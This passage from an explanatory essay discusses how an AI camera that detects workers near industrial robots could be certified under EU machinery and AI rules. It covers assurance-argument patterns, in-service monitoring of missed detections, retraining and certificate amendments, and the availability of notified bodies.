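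Locherer and colleagues call an assurance argument efficient if an assessor can examine each claim, inference and piece of evidence separately, without retesting the complete system. This requires claims precise enough to measure, models and assumptions the assessor can understand, and well-known tools and methods. For the same reason, they recommend starting with simple models and compact networks. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act mentions assurance arguments, so a maker cannot fail the examination just for not having written one.

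Wolny and colleagues found no detailed safety case for AI in machinery, and they note that following the existing guidance can hardly guarantee that a notified body will accept the result. They want to develop a public reference example to which anyone could add objections and replies. Small companies would probably benefit most, since Locherer and colleagues expect them to struggle with the cost of qualified tools and processes.

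### AMLAS and the word "sufficient"

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a popular method from the University of York. It consists of a set of argument patterns and a process for building the safety argument while developing the ML component. A pattern is an argument with blanks, such as "the data for [component] are sufficient for [requirement]", which the developers fill in and support with evidence. They don't have to invent a structure, and an examiner who knows the pattern can quickly see what is missing.

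Kläs, Adler and colleagues (2021) had problems applying AMLAS. Wolny and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that paper, explain one of these problems. Over many steps, AMLAS divides a claim that the system is sufficiently safe into claims that the training data are good enough and that the trained model is sufficiently correct. But these claims depend on each other. For example, two hundred images of crouching workers are enough if the trained network finds every crouching worker, but too few if it misses one in ten. An examiner therefore cannot approve the data first and then move on to the model, although the argument is divided to make this possible.

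*Using complementary risk acceptance criteria to structure assurance cases for safety-critical AI components* proposes an alternative that starts from the criteria by which people accept a risk. For the camera, one branch of the argument could show that the measured failure rate is below the limit, and another that the maker has taken every further reasonable measure. Better training data would be one of those measures and would not need its own threshold.

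The objection is serious, but a maker can avoid part of it and still use the patterns. An examiner can check whether anybody appears in both the training and the test images without knowing how accurate the network is. The table for the camera uses claims of this kind wherever possible. Some rows still depend on each other, because 150,000 hours in a few plants prove little if the workers there do not resemble later customers' workers.

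It is also uncertain how much assurance arguments improve safety. Wolny and colleagues acknowledge that the "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak", quoting a 2021 paper by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. They reply that the same is true of many methods in software and dependability engineering, because convincing experiments take a lot of work and money. That explains the lack of evidence, but it doesn't show that safety cases work. A small experiment seems feasible, though. Researchers could plant ten errors in a technical file, give the file to a group of examiners, give half of them an assurance argument as well, and compare how many errors each half finds. Until there is such evidence, the best reason for writing the argument is that it exposes assumptions such as the one about mist.

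### Five missed detections in a row

Several assumptions in the camera's safety argument can become false after the sale, and a safety performance indicator is a measurement used to detect this during operation. Locherer and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary performance figures, such as the share of people detected, because it checks whether a particular claim still holds. In their example, a person detector violates its safety argument if it misses somebody in more than a set number of successive images, such as five. The developers then look for the cause and update the system if necessary.

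At ten images a second, five misses last half a second, in which a person walks 80 centimetres. A run like this also tests the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose the network misses a person in 5% of images, and people are in view for one minute of every hour, which gives 600 images. If the misses were independent, five in a row would occur about

$$600\times0.05^5 \approx 1.9\times10^{-4}\text{ times per hour},$$

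or once in 5,300 hours. If the indicator goes off in the first week, the misses are probably not independent, and any calculation that multiplied them together is wrong.

The camera cannot count its own misses because it has no record of the people it fails to detect. The maker can use the scanner to count them, logging a miss whenever the scanner detects somebody after the network has reported nobody in five successive images. However, the scanner covers only a small area around the arm, so if the network misses a worker who turns back two metres away, the miss goes unrecorded.

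The argument allows one complete miss in 50,000 hours, or 0.08 a year for a camera that runs 4,000 hours a year. Two misses at one plant in a year may indicate a problem there, because the chance of that is 0.3%, but among 500 cameras one or two would reach that number each year by chance. The maker should therefore investigate each case and also compare the total for all 500 cameras with the 40 misses a year that the claim allows.

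This requires factories to send their data to the maker. Locherer and colleagues note that the necessary infrastructure may not always be possible or desirable for customers. The Machinery Regulation does not currently require such indicators, although the Commission must add rules on post-sale monitoring by August 2028. If the data give the maker reason to believe that the camera no longer conforms, the maker must correct, withdraw or recall it. If the camera endangers people, the maker must also inform the authorities immediately.

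### What retraining does to the certificate

If the indicator reveals a weakness, the maker will probably retrain the network. Annex VII, which governs type-examination, requires the maker to report every modification that may affect conformity, and the notified body must then approve the modification in an addition to the original certificate. The annex does not mention retraining, but retraining can change the network's output for any image, so the maker would struggle to argue that it leaves conformity unaffected.

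A type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years. A maker that retrains every six months would need about nine additions to the certificate, and Annex VII has no procedure for approving future versions in advance. Full quality assurance (module H) may be more practical. Under this module, the maker reports changes to its quality system, and if the approved system already covers retraining, a new version does not seem to need separate approval. The maker can then release updates faster, but the notified body may never test the version that protects workers.

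When the maker applies for an addition to the certificate, the examiners decide which tests to repeat. The maker can make retesting cheaper by keeping recordings from the camera's silent operation. The camera did not control the robot during that period, so workers would have moved the same way whichever network was running, and the maker can replay the recordings to the new version. Storing all 150,000 hours would take about 540 terabytes, but keeping only the one minute per hour with people in view would take 9. The replay cannot include people whom both the old network and the checking sensor missed. The maker also has to keep the recordings out of the training data.

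The camera must also be able to identify its installed safety software at any time. If the certificate names a software version, an inspector can therefore compare it with the installed one.

The certificate can be at risk even if the maker never changes the network. Dancert has to keep up with the generally acknowledged state of the art, and must tell the maker if progress suggests that the camera may no longer comply. Person detection is improving quickly, so a miss rate that examiners accept in 2027 may look poor by 2030. A simplified renewal without new tests is possible only if neither the camera nor the state of the art has changed. The maker also has to apply between twelve and six months before the certificate expires. If it misses that window, the review can lead only to an addition to the existing certificate, which still expires on its original date.

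### Certified products and the bodies that certify them

Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a certificate for a camera sensor that stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, when a person is in a critical zone. The company calls it the first of its kind in the world. The sensor is certified to SIL 1, the lowest level under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the same range as PL b and PL c together, so the sensor would not be enough by itself for a robot cell that needs PL d. A certificate under EN 61508 also does not replace an EU type-examination.

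Two TÜV SÜD certificates for conventional products from Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, show how certifiers word the scope. One, issued under the new regulation, covers the PNOZmulti 2 safety controller. It cites the articles for both Part A and Part B of Annex I, and similar wording would spare the camera maker from choosing between the two readings of "self-evolving". The other, issued under the old directive, covers a camera-based guard for press brakes. It states the supply voltage, an operating temperature of 0 to 50 °C and a scanning range of 0.1 to 10 metres.

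Limits like these would cover few of the conditions that affect the AI camera, which could fail at 20 °C and a distance of three metres because a worker is wearing floor-coloured overalls. Its certificate should also state the permitted lighting, dust, mounting height and clothing, and the network version. Annex VII allows this, since a notified body may attach conditions to a certificate. Both Pilz certificates also include the test report and the user documentation as mandatory parts. If Dancert did the same, the maker would have to repeat every limit in the user documentation, because the factory may never see the report.

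How quickly other products follow depends partly on the notified bodies. Locherer and colleagues repeat a warning by Burden, Stenberg and Flink (2024) that notified bodies for AI safety systems may be in short supply. A national authority has to assess and designate each body before it can start work, and the body needs people who understand both functional safety and machine learning. Retraining adds to the work. If 50 makers each released two new versions a year, the notified bodies would receive 100 requests for additions on top of first examinations.

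The 2026 amendment eases the shortage a little, because a notified body for machinery no longer needs a second designation under the AI Act. But that designation would have shown which technologies the body was competent to assess, with a separate code for AI that processes images and video. Dancert's list of machinery categories has no entry for this kind of AI, so the camera maker should ask Dancert how many neural networks its examiners have assessed.
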